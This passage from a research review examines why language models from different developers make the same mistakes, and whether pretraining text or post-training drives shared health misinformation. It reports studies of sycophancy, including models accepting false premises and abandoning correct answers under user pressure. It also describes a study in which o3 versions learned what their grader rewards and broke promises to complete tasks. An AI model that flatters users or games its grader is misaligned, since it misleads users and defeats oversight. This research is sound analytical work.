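If two models each give the correct one of four options a probability of 60% on average, they would agree by chance 41% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 for the correct option plus 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 3 for the wrong ones). If they actually agree 70% of the time, they exceed chance by 0.29 out of a possible 0.59, which gives a similarity of about 0.49. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. An older measure, error consistency, overstated similarity because it counted two different wrong answers as agreement.

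Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, so post-training may contribute to it, though this part of the analysis was preliminary.

Newer models from competing companies also make some of the same errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model. Ding estimated that they would do so 27% to 38% of the time by chance, given each model's preference for certain answer letters. Each pair of models had only 12 to 15 joint errors, and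 for one of the three pairs the agreement above the estimated rate could be due to chance. Ding lists shared pretraining biases, shared misconceptions and flawed questions as possible causes.

### Pairing models from different families

If developers' own choices caused most errors, models from different developers would rarely make the same ones. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, on five sets of true and false claims. To compare families, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim was true. They then compared the errors of different models' probes, rather than errors in the models' written answers.

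| Type of probe | Pair of models | Error correlation | Both accept the same false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on average activations | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Based on average activations | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Based on logistic regression | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Based on logistic regression | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation with both types of probe but barely changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. One reason is that about half of the joint errors came from the formula's first term, the overlap expected by chance, which a lower correlation does not reduce. The pairs from different families also included some of the less accurate models, whose extra errors offset part of the gain. When Gorbett and colleagues left out the two families with only one model each, the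 accuracy gap disappeared, but mixing families still helped by no more than about one percentage point. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

One company's post-training can't explain errors that persist across families. Similar corpora could explain them, but so could similar post-training methods, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest some causes that involve neither, including a bias towards saying yes. In the models' written answers, pairs jointly accepted 30.2% of the false claims. When the researchers raised the threshold for a yes so that each model accepted only as many claims as its probe did, the figure fell to 13.3%. More than half of the overlap had therefore come from the bias. Two models with this bias will accept many of the same false claims even if neither has learned any of them from its corpus.

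Of the five sets of claims, the one drawn from TruthfulQA comes closest to testing misinformation. With the yes-bias removed, pairs of models accepted the same false TruthfulQA claim 21.0% of the time, well above the average of 13.3%. That fits the idea that common misconceptions mislead many models, but the rate was almost as high, 20.7%, on a set that tests whether one sentence follows from another, where popular misconceptions play little part.

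The error correlation on TruthfulQA was 0.24, about the same as the average of 0.25 for all five sets. This is weak evidence that false text has no effect, because nearly all of TruthfulQA's questions concern misconceptions. If false text made all of those questions harder about equally, it would raise both models' error rates, and the extra joint errors would appear in the first term of the formula instead of the correlation. To detect the effect as a correlation, researchers would need a set of claims whose support in web text varies widely.

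### Larger groups of models

Some companies use panels of language models to grade other models' answers, in the hope that different judges will cancel out each other's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

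effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

where k is the number of judges. For this panel, the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many judges someone added, the total would stay below 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes, if the average correlation stayed the same.

The three most highly correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had a correlation of 0.60. Two judges from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than average. The results hardly changed when Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the labels. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

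All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the errors on these 51 items were incorrect answers of "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. The judges seem to apply this label too readily, or to understand it differently from the human annotators. False claims on the web are unlikely to explain either problem.

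The error correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often a whole group will fail on the same question. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and every pair has exactly one error in common. All three might miss one question together, and each miss a different one of the others alone. Or each pair might miss a different question together. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but the share of questions that all three get wrong is 25% in the first and zero in the second.

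Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, examined 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the error correlation between each pair of language models predicted only 2.3%. Evidently, some problems are hard for every model for a reason that pairwise correlations don't capture. But with only 17 problems, a few faulty answer keys would change the result a lot.

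Chen's most useful result for research on chatbots comes from asking the same science questions with and without answer options. When 79 of the questions had four options, at least one model got each of them right. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed the same ten of the 79 (12.7%). Guessing explains much of the difference, because if 50 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million. Users of health chatbots type questions without options, so multiple-choice tests may greatly underestimate how often every chatbot fails. However, a panel of five language models graded the written answers, and Kohli's results suggest that such judges could share grading errors.

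### Question difficulty

Two models can fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. Treating a model with 80% accuracy as having an 80% chance of answering every question correctly makes these shared failures look like evidence of a connection between the models.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data with a method from educational testing that gives each question its own difficulty and each model its own ability. This removed much of the excess correlation on HELM and made some of it slightly negative. Some excess correlation remained on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the models formed two groups that seemed to reflect who had made them rather than their accuracy or the subjects they did well in.

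This is weaker evidence that difficulty explains most of the agreement than it looks, because the method estimates a question's difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model gets a question wrong, the method classes the question as hard and attributes the shared error to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a great deal in common, the models' errors appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlation emerged only when the researchers added models from other developers, which gave them a more general estimate of difficulty. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

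The same problem would affect a study of misinformation. Suppose that in every developer's corpus, most of the text that takes a side on whether fluoride is linked to cancer says it is, and every model repeats the claim. The analysis would classify the question as hard and find no excess correlation, even though false text had caused all the errors. To avoid this, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models' answers.

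The 100 people who labelled each item often disagreed, and Kohli used their disagreement to measure the item's difficulty. The panel of models was 22 percentage points less accurate than simulated independent judges with the same error rates. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% when difficulty was measured on a finer scale. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

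The apparent conflict between these results and the reanalysis by Jo and colleagues may arise because "difficulty" means different things in the two cases. A question can be easy for people and hard for models. In the trivia experiments by Kandpal and colleagues, people with access to the background text did best on the facts that were rarest in training corpora, where models did worst. An estimate of difficulty based on human disagreement therefore probably misses some of what makes a question hard for a model, while one based on the models' own answers includes everything that misleads them, including false text. The true contribution of difficulty probably lies between the two estimates.

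### Tempting options and faulty tests

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their chance rates treat all wrong options as equally likely. If one tempting option on each HELM question attracted 75% of wrong answers and the other two wrong options attracted 12.5% each, two models that chose independently would agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, of the questions that both got wrong. This is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed, so tempting options could explain the agreement without any further connection between the models.

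A wrong option may be tempting because it repeats a falsehood that is common on the web, in which case the pretraining explanation would be right. But exam writers also invent plausible wrong options, for example by changing one step of a correct argument. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option was attractive. Scarce text is a likelier cause than misinformation here, since there is probably little deliberate misinformation online about most points of Colombian law. A model that hasn't learned the Colombian rule may choose an option that would be right in another country. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

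Models prefer some answer options regardless of the question. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages, asking each question 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It still strongly preferred certain options when Bradley removed the question too and showed it only the answer options.

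Models may also agree on an answer that is marked wrong but is actually correct. Bradley examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that was marked wrong. In six of those, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare in the test as a whole but much more common where models agree most, which is where researchers would look for shared misconceptions. In health research, someone should therefore check the answer key against current evidence before treating unanimous errors as a sign of misinformation.

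The format of the test also increases agreement between models. Ali traced the largest pattern in models' errors to a preference for certain answer letters. The small model responsible answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the options in all four positions, which removed most of the pattern. The rest depended mainly on a few models, especially two pairs of near-duplicates, such as successive versions of Meta's Llama. Ali mentions shared training data as a possible reason these pairs failed together but did not test it.

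Grading faults can also create false patterns. Chen first scored answers with a program that looked for the first letter in a reply. The program marked down models that wrote long replies, and one such model's score rose 26 percentage points when Chen corrected the fault. If models from several developers are similarly wordy, a fault like this will make them appear to share errors of knowledge.

Finally, developers tune their models for many of the same benchmarks. Both leaderboards in the study by Kim and colleagues use questions from MMLU or its successor, MMLU-Pro, and require an answer to every question. Two models that would express uncertainty in conversation must each pick an option, and will often pick the same plausible but wrong one. Distillation can also pass errors from one company's models to another's.

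### What a study of support ratios would require

Language models from different developers make the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent. Almost all of the evidence for this comes from exam questions, mathematics and short reading tasks. None of the studies varied only the training text, and none measured how often web text supports the wrong answers. They therefore show that models share errors, but not that pretraining text is the cause.

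What is missing is a study that measures shared errors and support ratios for the same health claims. Researchers would choose a large set of claims, some true and some refuted, and estimate the support ratio of each in several corpora. They would then ask models from different developers about every claim and run a regression, a calculation that estimates how strongly each of several factors predicts an outcome:

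shared failure = a + b₁ × support ratio + b₂ × amount of text + b₃ × difficulty + b₄ × notoriety + unexplained variation.

The outcome would be the share of model pairs from different developers in which both models endorse the same false claim. For example, if six of eight models endorse a claim, 15 of the 28 pairs do. Models should answer in their own words because of the problems with multiple-choice tests. The researchers should ask each question several times and phrase the questions so that the correct answer is "yes" about half the time, which would reveal a bias towards agreeing. The main result would be b₁, the change in shared failures as the support ratio rises and the other factors stay the same.

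Parts of the method already exist. To estimate support ratios, researchers could adapt a procedure from *Cite Pretrain* (2025), which uses a language model to break each question into factual claims, retrieves the 200 most relevant passages for each claim and checks whether they support it. They would also have to count the passages that reject the claim, and take a random sample as well, since the top 200 search results may favour one side. To measure the amount of text, they could follow *LMEnt* (2025), which indexes a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens by the people, places and things mentioned in it, including indirect mentions, and breaks down models' accuracy by how often a question's subject and answer appear together.

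A study would have to measure a claim's difficulty by testing people, for instance by recording how often medical students judge the claim correctly after reading a neutral summary of the evidence. It would also need a separate term for notoriety, because developers have probably done more to correct famous falsehoods. The number of published fact-checks about a claim could be a rough measure of its notoriety. Without this term, a claim with a high support ratio that developers have paid a lot of attention to could make false text look harmless.

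The researchers could also check whether a model's own training text predicts its errors better than other text does. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses a similar comparison for word statistics. It uses counts from a model's training corpus to predict the probabilities that the model gives to words, then repeats the analysis with counts from a different corpus. For health claims, the comparison would be informative only where corpora differ, and the support ratios that Jia and colleagues estimated rank the claims in nearly the same order in Dolma and RedPajama. The best test cases are exceptions such as magnet therapy for arthritis, whose support ratio was 95% in C4 but 54% in RedPajama. If those estimates are accurate, models trained on C4 should recommend magnets more often than models trained on RedPajama.

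Jia and colleagues came closest to this study, but their 12 claims were too few. If the true correlation between support ratios and failures is 0.28, as in their data, researchers would need about 100 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more to separate it from the effects of difficulty and notoriety. Testing more models would not make up for having too few claims. The 71 models on HELM form 2,485 pairs, but they all answered the same questions. The support ratios would also have to be more precise. Estimating one to within five percentage points requires about 400 documents that take a side, but Jia and colleagues labelled at most 100 per claim, and many of those took no side.

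Even a clear effect might explain only part of the shared errors. If two models' errors were related only through support ratios, the correlation between their errors would equal the product of each model's correlation with the ratios. With a correlation of 0.28 for each model, the product is about 0.08, less than a third of the 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs from different families. To produce the full 0.26, each model's errors would need a correlation of about 0.51 with the support ratios.

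A regression would show whether support ratios predict which failures models share. It could not prove that false text causes those failures, since a claim's plausibility may make both web authors and language models more likely to produce it. If support ratios did predict shared failures, researchers would have better grounds for the expensive next step of removing the endorsing pages from a corpus and retraining the models.

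## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Researchers can test whether similar post-training causes shared failures by comparing a base model with the assistant made from it, or by comparing assistants that different teams built on the same base model. Both comparisons are possible because a few developers have released their models at several stages of training. Several studies from 2026 used these releases, mostly with general questions rather than health claims.

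### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

Suppose a user says that magnets have helped their arthritis and asks which strength to buy. One answer recommends a strength, and another explains that there is no good evidence that magnets help. A rater may prefer the recommendation because it is pleasant to read and fully answers the question, and may not know that the premise is wrong.

Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a separate reward model, which scores answers by how much raters would probably like them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. If raters tend to prefer agreement, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly in general, even on subjects that no rater saw.

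Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the reinforcement step mathematically. In their idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a user's false claim get one score and all answers that correct it get another. The share of agreeing answers after training is then

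new share = wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p),

where p is the share before training and w is the weight of an agreeing answer relative to a correcting one.

| Agreeing answers before training | After training, w = 3 | After training, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 17% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 30% | 56% | 81% |

A biased reward can turn an occasional error into the usual answer, but it has much less effect if the model almost always corrects the claim before post-training. If a model roughly matches the frequencies in its corpus, biased ratings will therefore cause far more errors on a claim with 30% support than on one with 2%. Failures could then correlate with the support ratio even though the model would usually have answered correctly without the biased ratings, so such a correlation wouldn't rule out post-training as a cause.

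Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. In the second case, the assistant picks up a false belief from the people who rate its answers, so cleaning the corpus would not keep it out. The researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

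Developers who hire raters with similar tastes would produce similar assistants. Developers also tune their models for many of the same tests, most of which reward guessing, and use one another's models to generate and judge training data. For example, the preference data for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 includes pairs of answers judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and pairs written by Alibaba's Qwen models.

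### Biases that reward models share

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that ratings cause sycophancy. They found sycophancy in five assistants across four kinds of task. In existing data, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

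Later work measured the bias in more reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added a wrong answer from the user to each question and checked whether the reward model preferred that answer to the correct one. All five reward models preferred the wrong answer more than 24% of the time, and the two worst did so 63% and 58% of the time.

For each question containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less common where corrections had.

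So the same process made answers more truthful on most questions. It would produce shared failures only if reward models from different developers favoured agreement on the same questions. Shapira and colleagues found similar overall rates across reward models, but the questions may have differed.

Replacing human raters with a language model may not remove the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) examined ratings by models that followed a constitution, a written set of principles for an assistant's behaviour. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet a reward model fitted to the ratings still rewarded it. This happened with all three models in the study.

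A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, which described a grader that rewards finishing the task to one copy and a grader that rewards honesty to the other. Both sets of documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

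A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning had evidently made the model more responsive to what it had learned about its grader. None of the tasks involved health advice, and OpenAI's released models also go through safety training. But if assistants from several companies learn to produce what their graders reward, errors that all the graders miss could become common to all the assistants.

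### Requests that contradict what a model knows

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best medical evidence that assistants put compliance before knowledge. The researchers used drugs with both a brand name and a generic name. Acetaminophen and Tylenol, for example, are the same drug, so a request to explain why one is safer than the other makes no sense. They had previously found that all five models in the study could match such names almost perfectly.

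Three OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) complied with all 50 illogical requests, and Meta's Llama 3 8B complied with 47. The larger Llama 3 70B rejected the most requests, but only 21 of the 50.

Telling the models that they could refuse raised rejections to 32 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o, but hardly changed the Llama models' behaviour. Adding a reminder to recall the relevant facts led GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reject 47 of the 50 requests and explain that the two names meant the same drug. Llama 3 70B rejected 46 and GPT-4o-mini 31. Llama 3 8B mostly refused too, but without giving the correct reason.

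Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's rejections rose from 12 to 100, and Llama 3 8B's from 30 to 99. The refusals also extended to requests involving equivalent names for singers, writers and places, and scores on general and medical tests hardly fell. However, the models also became somewhat too ready to refuse, complying with only 15 and 12 of 20 reasonable requests.

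False web text is an unlikely cause of the original failure. Few web pages probably argue that acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, and the models knew that the two are the same drug. Further training on a few hundred examples removed the failure without changing the pretraining corpus, as the post-training explanation predicts. However, the study did not include base models. A base model might also have complied, because a request for an explanation in text is usually followed by one. In that case, the original post-training would have failed to remove the habit rather than created it.

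The models in this study are old, and newer ones may refuse such requests more often. The experiment is still useful evidence about the cause because it separates the information a model has learned from how it responds to requests.

### When agreement appears in training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage at which sycophancy appears. They tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between three and eight billion parameters, at each stage of training. They used three tests:

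- After a model had answered a medical or mathematics question correctly, a user disputed the answer in four increasingly forceful ways. The score is the rate at which the model switched to a wrong answer.
- A user described their background and beliefs, then asked for the model's opinion on a related question. The score is the rate of agreement, where 50% would be neutral.
- A user asked for personal advice or made a statement that rested on an assumption. The score combines how often the model validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance and accepted the user's assumption.

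The table gives the average score of the three models after each stage. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. The released versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
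| Agreeing with an opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Personal advice and assumptions | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training made little difference on average. It raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the increase on the advice test came from supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during the final reinforcement learning, although raters' tastes should matter less for tasks with checkable answers.

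Unlike the other behaviors in the advice test, accepting an assumption was already common in the base models, and for most models the rate changed little during post-training. Of the behaviors measured, this is the closest to answering a question that presupposes a claim, so a chatbot that explains how magnets cure arthritis may be repeating something it learned in pretraining. However, the statements in the test were subjective, and many of the base models' answers were incoherent, so Yang and colleagues had to filter them.

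Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. They tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one set of tests, a sentence before the question named a wrong answer, as in "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

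For each question, they measured how far the model's own answer led in log probability and how much the user's sentence reduced that lead. If the sentence reduces the lead by 2, a model whose correct answer led by 3 still answers correctly, but a model whose correct answer led by only 1 changes its answer. Two models can therefore be equally susceptible to a claim while one changes its answer much more often.

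A claim placed before the question influenced every base model. The base models also gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Ten comparisons of this kind, on four sets of questions, had the same direction before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. However, part of the effect came from merely mentioning an answer, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. Post-training made the lead of a model's preferred answer over the alternatives two to twenty times larger, so assistants often changed their answers less even though the claims influenced them no less.

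When the user instead objected, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even after Yao and colleagues adjusted for how firmly the models held them. The released assistants gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly.

These results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose base models gave up correct answers more readily than the finished assistants did. Both studies tested Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3. It gave way 59% of the time in Yang's test but no more than 20% of the time in Yao's. The objections probably explain much of the difference. Yao's objections included no reasons, while Yang's escalated to arguments and citations. A base model that treats claims in its prompt as evidence would be much more likely to give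 way to a citation than to "Are you sure?"

Another conflict is harder to explain. Yao and colleagues found that base models followed a claim in the prompt at least as readily as assistants did. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues, such as a suggested answer or a fake earlier reply, to the prompts of base models and assistants. Llama 3.1's base model switched from a correct answer to the suggested wrong one 11 times, while the assistant did so about 5,950 times. Three other base models also switched far less often than their assistants. Four of the five model families were also in Yao's study. A base model that handles assistant-style prompts badly has fewer correct answers to switch from, but that could explain only part of such a large gap.

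Most audits of health chatbots use a single question per conversation, so they are more likely to detect a model accepting a claim in the prompt than giving in when a user objects to its answer. Yang's and Yao's results suggest that base models already accept such claims, which is evidence against post-training as the cause of failures on questions that presuppose them. Gupta's results point the other way. Post-training is a more plausible cause when a chatbot first rejects a claim about vaccines and then gives in after the user insists.

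### Training on other models' outputs

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, show how one developer's model can pass sycophancy to another's. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then had a user dispute the answers. OLMo 3 gave in to the user 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training.

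In about half of the preference data, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Such pairs are an inexpensive way to teach a model what a better answer looks like, but Qwen3-32B was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it was sycophantic 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

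The researchers then repeated the training with 15 pairs of teacher models from three families. The ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Because they chose the teachers and kept the prompts the same, this is good evidence that the teachers' sycophancy affects the student's.

The preference data contained no obvious sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. Just 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 was sycophantic. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect.

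On their objection test, Yang and colleagues found that the rate at which OLMo 3 gave way rose by only 3.3 points at the same stage of training. Their test applied more pressure, and OLMo 3 already gave way 60.5% of the time before the preference training. With a starting rate that high, the test may be poor at detecting a habit that appears under mild pressure. The studies agree more closely on Tülu 3, which gave way slightly less often after its original preference training. The data for that training came from a mixed pool of models, and when Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, preference training more than doubled the rate at which Tülu 3 gave way.

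Other models also wrote much of the text for supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues point out that these models had been through preference training themselves, so human ratings could influence an open model indirectly even when its own preference stage changes little.

Blank's experiments show that models from different developers can acquire a common fault without learning it from the same web pages. That fault was a readiness to give way, not belief in a particular falsehood, so the experiments don't show that a false claim about fluoride would spread in the same way.

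### The same false claims before and after

TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, allows a more direct comparison. Yao and colleagues ran it on each version of their models, using multiple-choice questions with at most four options and no claim from a user. The table also gives scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct have the same base model.

| Assistant | TruthfulQA: base model | TruthfulQA: assistant | MMLU: base model | MMLU: assistant |
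|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 38% | 45% | 56% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 41% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 | 41% | 48% | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 62% | 68% | 71% | 71% |
| Mistral | 39% | 54% | 58% | 58% |

All five assistants rejected misconceptions better than their base models did, by 6 to 17 percentage points, while their general knowledge barely changed. If post-training were the main source of false answers to direct questions, their scores on misconceptions should have fallen. *More RLHF, More Trust?* did find a drop, on average, in the models it examined, so the effect evidently depends on what developers do in post-training.

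Two of the assistants were built on Llama 3.1 and so share the same pretraining text, but Meta's post-training raised the score by 17 points and the Allen Institute's raised it by 7. The base models of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral scored within three points of one another, while the assistants built on them differed by as much as 13 points. How often these assistants accept a misconception therefore depends in large part on the developers' choices in post-training.

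The remaining errors may still come from pretraining. Even Llama 3.1 Instruct chose a wrong answer on 42% of the questions. To find out where those errors came from, researchers would have to check whether its base model and Tülu 3 chose the same wrong options, which the accuracy scores don't show. The scores also combine many kinds of misconceptions, so they don't show whether the improvement was larger for vaccines than for supplements.

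### How post-training can hide the influence of a corpus

If post-training removes false answers on some topics but not others, it can hide a strong effect of web text. In Dolma, a claim about vaccines and autism has a support ratio of 31%, and one about magnets and arthritis has a ratio of 66%. Suppose a base model endorses each claim at a rate equal to its support ratio. A developer then trains the model to correct the vaccine claim, which cuts the odds of an endorsement over a correction to a tenth. By Shapira's formula, with w equal to 0.1, the endorsement rate for the vaccine claim falls to 4%. The rate for the magnet claim stays at 66% if the developer does nothing about it.

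Someone who tested only the assistant could conclude that the 46,000 documents linking vaccines to autism had no effect, even though the effect would be plain in the base model. Outsiders can't test the base models behind most commercial chatbots, but they could test open base models, and the assistants made from them, on the 12 claims that Jia and colleagues studied. If developers' corrections hide the influence of web text, support ratios should predict the base models' answers better than they predict the assistants' answers. None of the studies that compare training stages has run this test.

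Such a comparison would assume that pretraining and post-training are separate, but in practice each affects the other. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model based on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and one based on Llama to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings.

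The researchers found the same difference in the base models' own word probabilities, and it persisted when they trained new reward models with identical ratings and settings. A reward model could in principle inherit a false health claim in the same way and pass it on to an assistant. A researcher comparing models before and after post-training would then attribute the error to post-training. But the study concerned values such as freedom and friendship, and ratings may correct factual errors more easily than they change values.

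Post-trained models can also influence pretraining. Gupta and colleagues note that Alibaba used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. Of the five base models they tested, only Qwen2.5 followed misleading cues as readily as an assistant. It also had by far the best TruthfulQA score of any base model in Yao's tests. The earlier assistants' influence on the data could explain both results, but no one has tested this by training Qwen2.5 without it.

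A more reliable approach is to swap the fine-tuning data between base models, as Itzhak and colleagues did for cognitive biases. In their main experiment, which used a less compute-intensive substitute for full fine-tuning, the models grouped by base model rather than by fine-tuning data. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned. Both of these base models have about seven billion parameters, so a difference in size is unlikely to explain this second result, though it might explain the first. Cognitive biases may be harder to change than answers about drugs, which 300 examples were enough to correct. Applying the same design to health claims would require only existing base models and new fine-tuning, which would take far less compute than pretraining on a filtered corpus.

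## Experiments that change the question or the form of the answer

Swapping fine-tuning data between base models changes the model being tested. It takes fewer resources to use a finished chatbot as it is and change the question or the required form of the answer. Outsiders can do this even with commercial chatbots whose training data is secret.

A model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it answers. So if a model corrects a claim in one wording and accepts it in another, a change in the training data can't be the reason.

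When Jia and colleagues asked questions that presupposed a false claim, endorsements rose from 10% to 31%. Sycophancy could explain the rise, but so could imitation of the training data, because the wording of a question may affect which part of the corpus the model imitates. Using false premises that nobody has written about is one way to tell these explanations apart.

### Premises with no source on the web

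In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) used premises of this kind about German politics instead of health. They wrote 1,104 questions in German, each presupposing that a party leader had done something at another party's conference. One question was whether the right-wing AfD resented that Tino Chrupalla, one of its leaders, had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. Llama answered yes and added that some AfD members had criticized this as cooperation with a party they reject.

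The researchers asked three models every question three times. Seven annotators then judged whether each answer rejected the premise, accepted it or left the matter unclear.

| Model | Rejected the premise | Unclear | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 6% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 2% | 6% | 92% |

(The paper's text gives 50% as Llama's rejection rate, but its tables show that this is the rate at which Llama accepted the premise.)

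The web presumably has no reports of these invented events, so the models are unlikely to have learned of them in pretraining. A model can therefore accept a false premise even if its corpus contains no misinformation on the subject. Models can also share this failure. Llama's and Mistral's acceptance rates add up to 142%, so both must have accepted the premise in at least 42% of cases.

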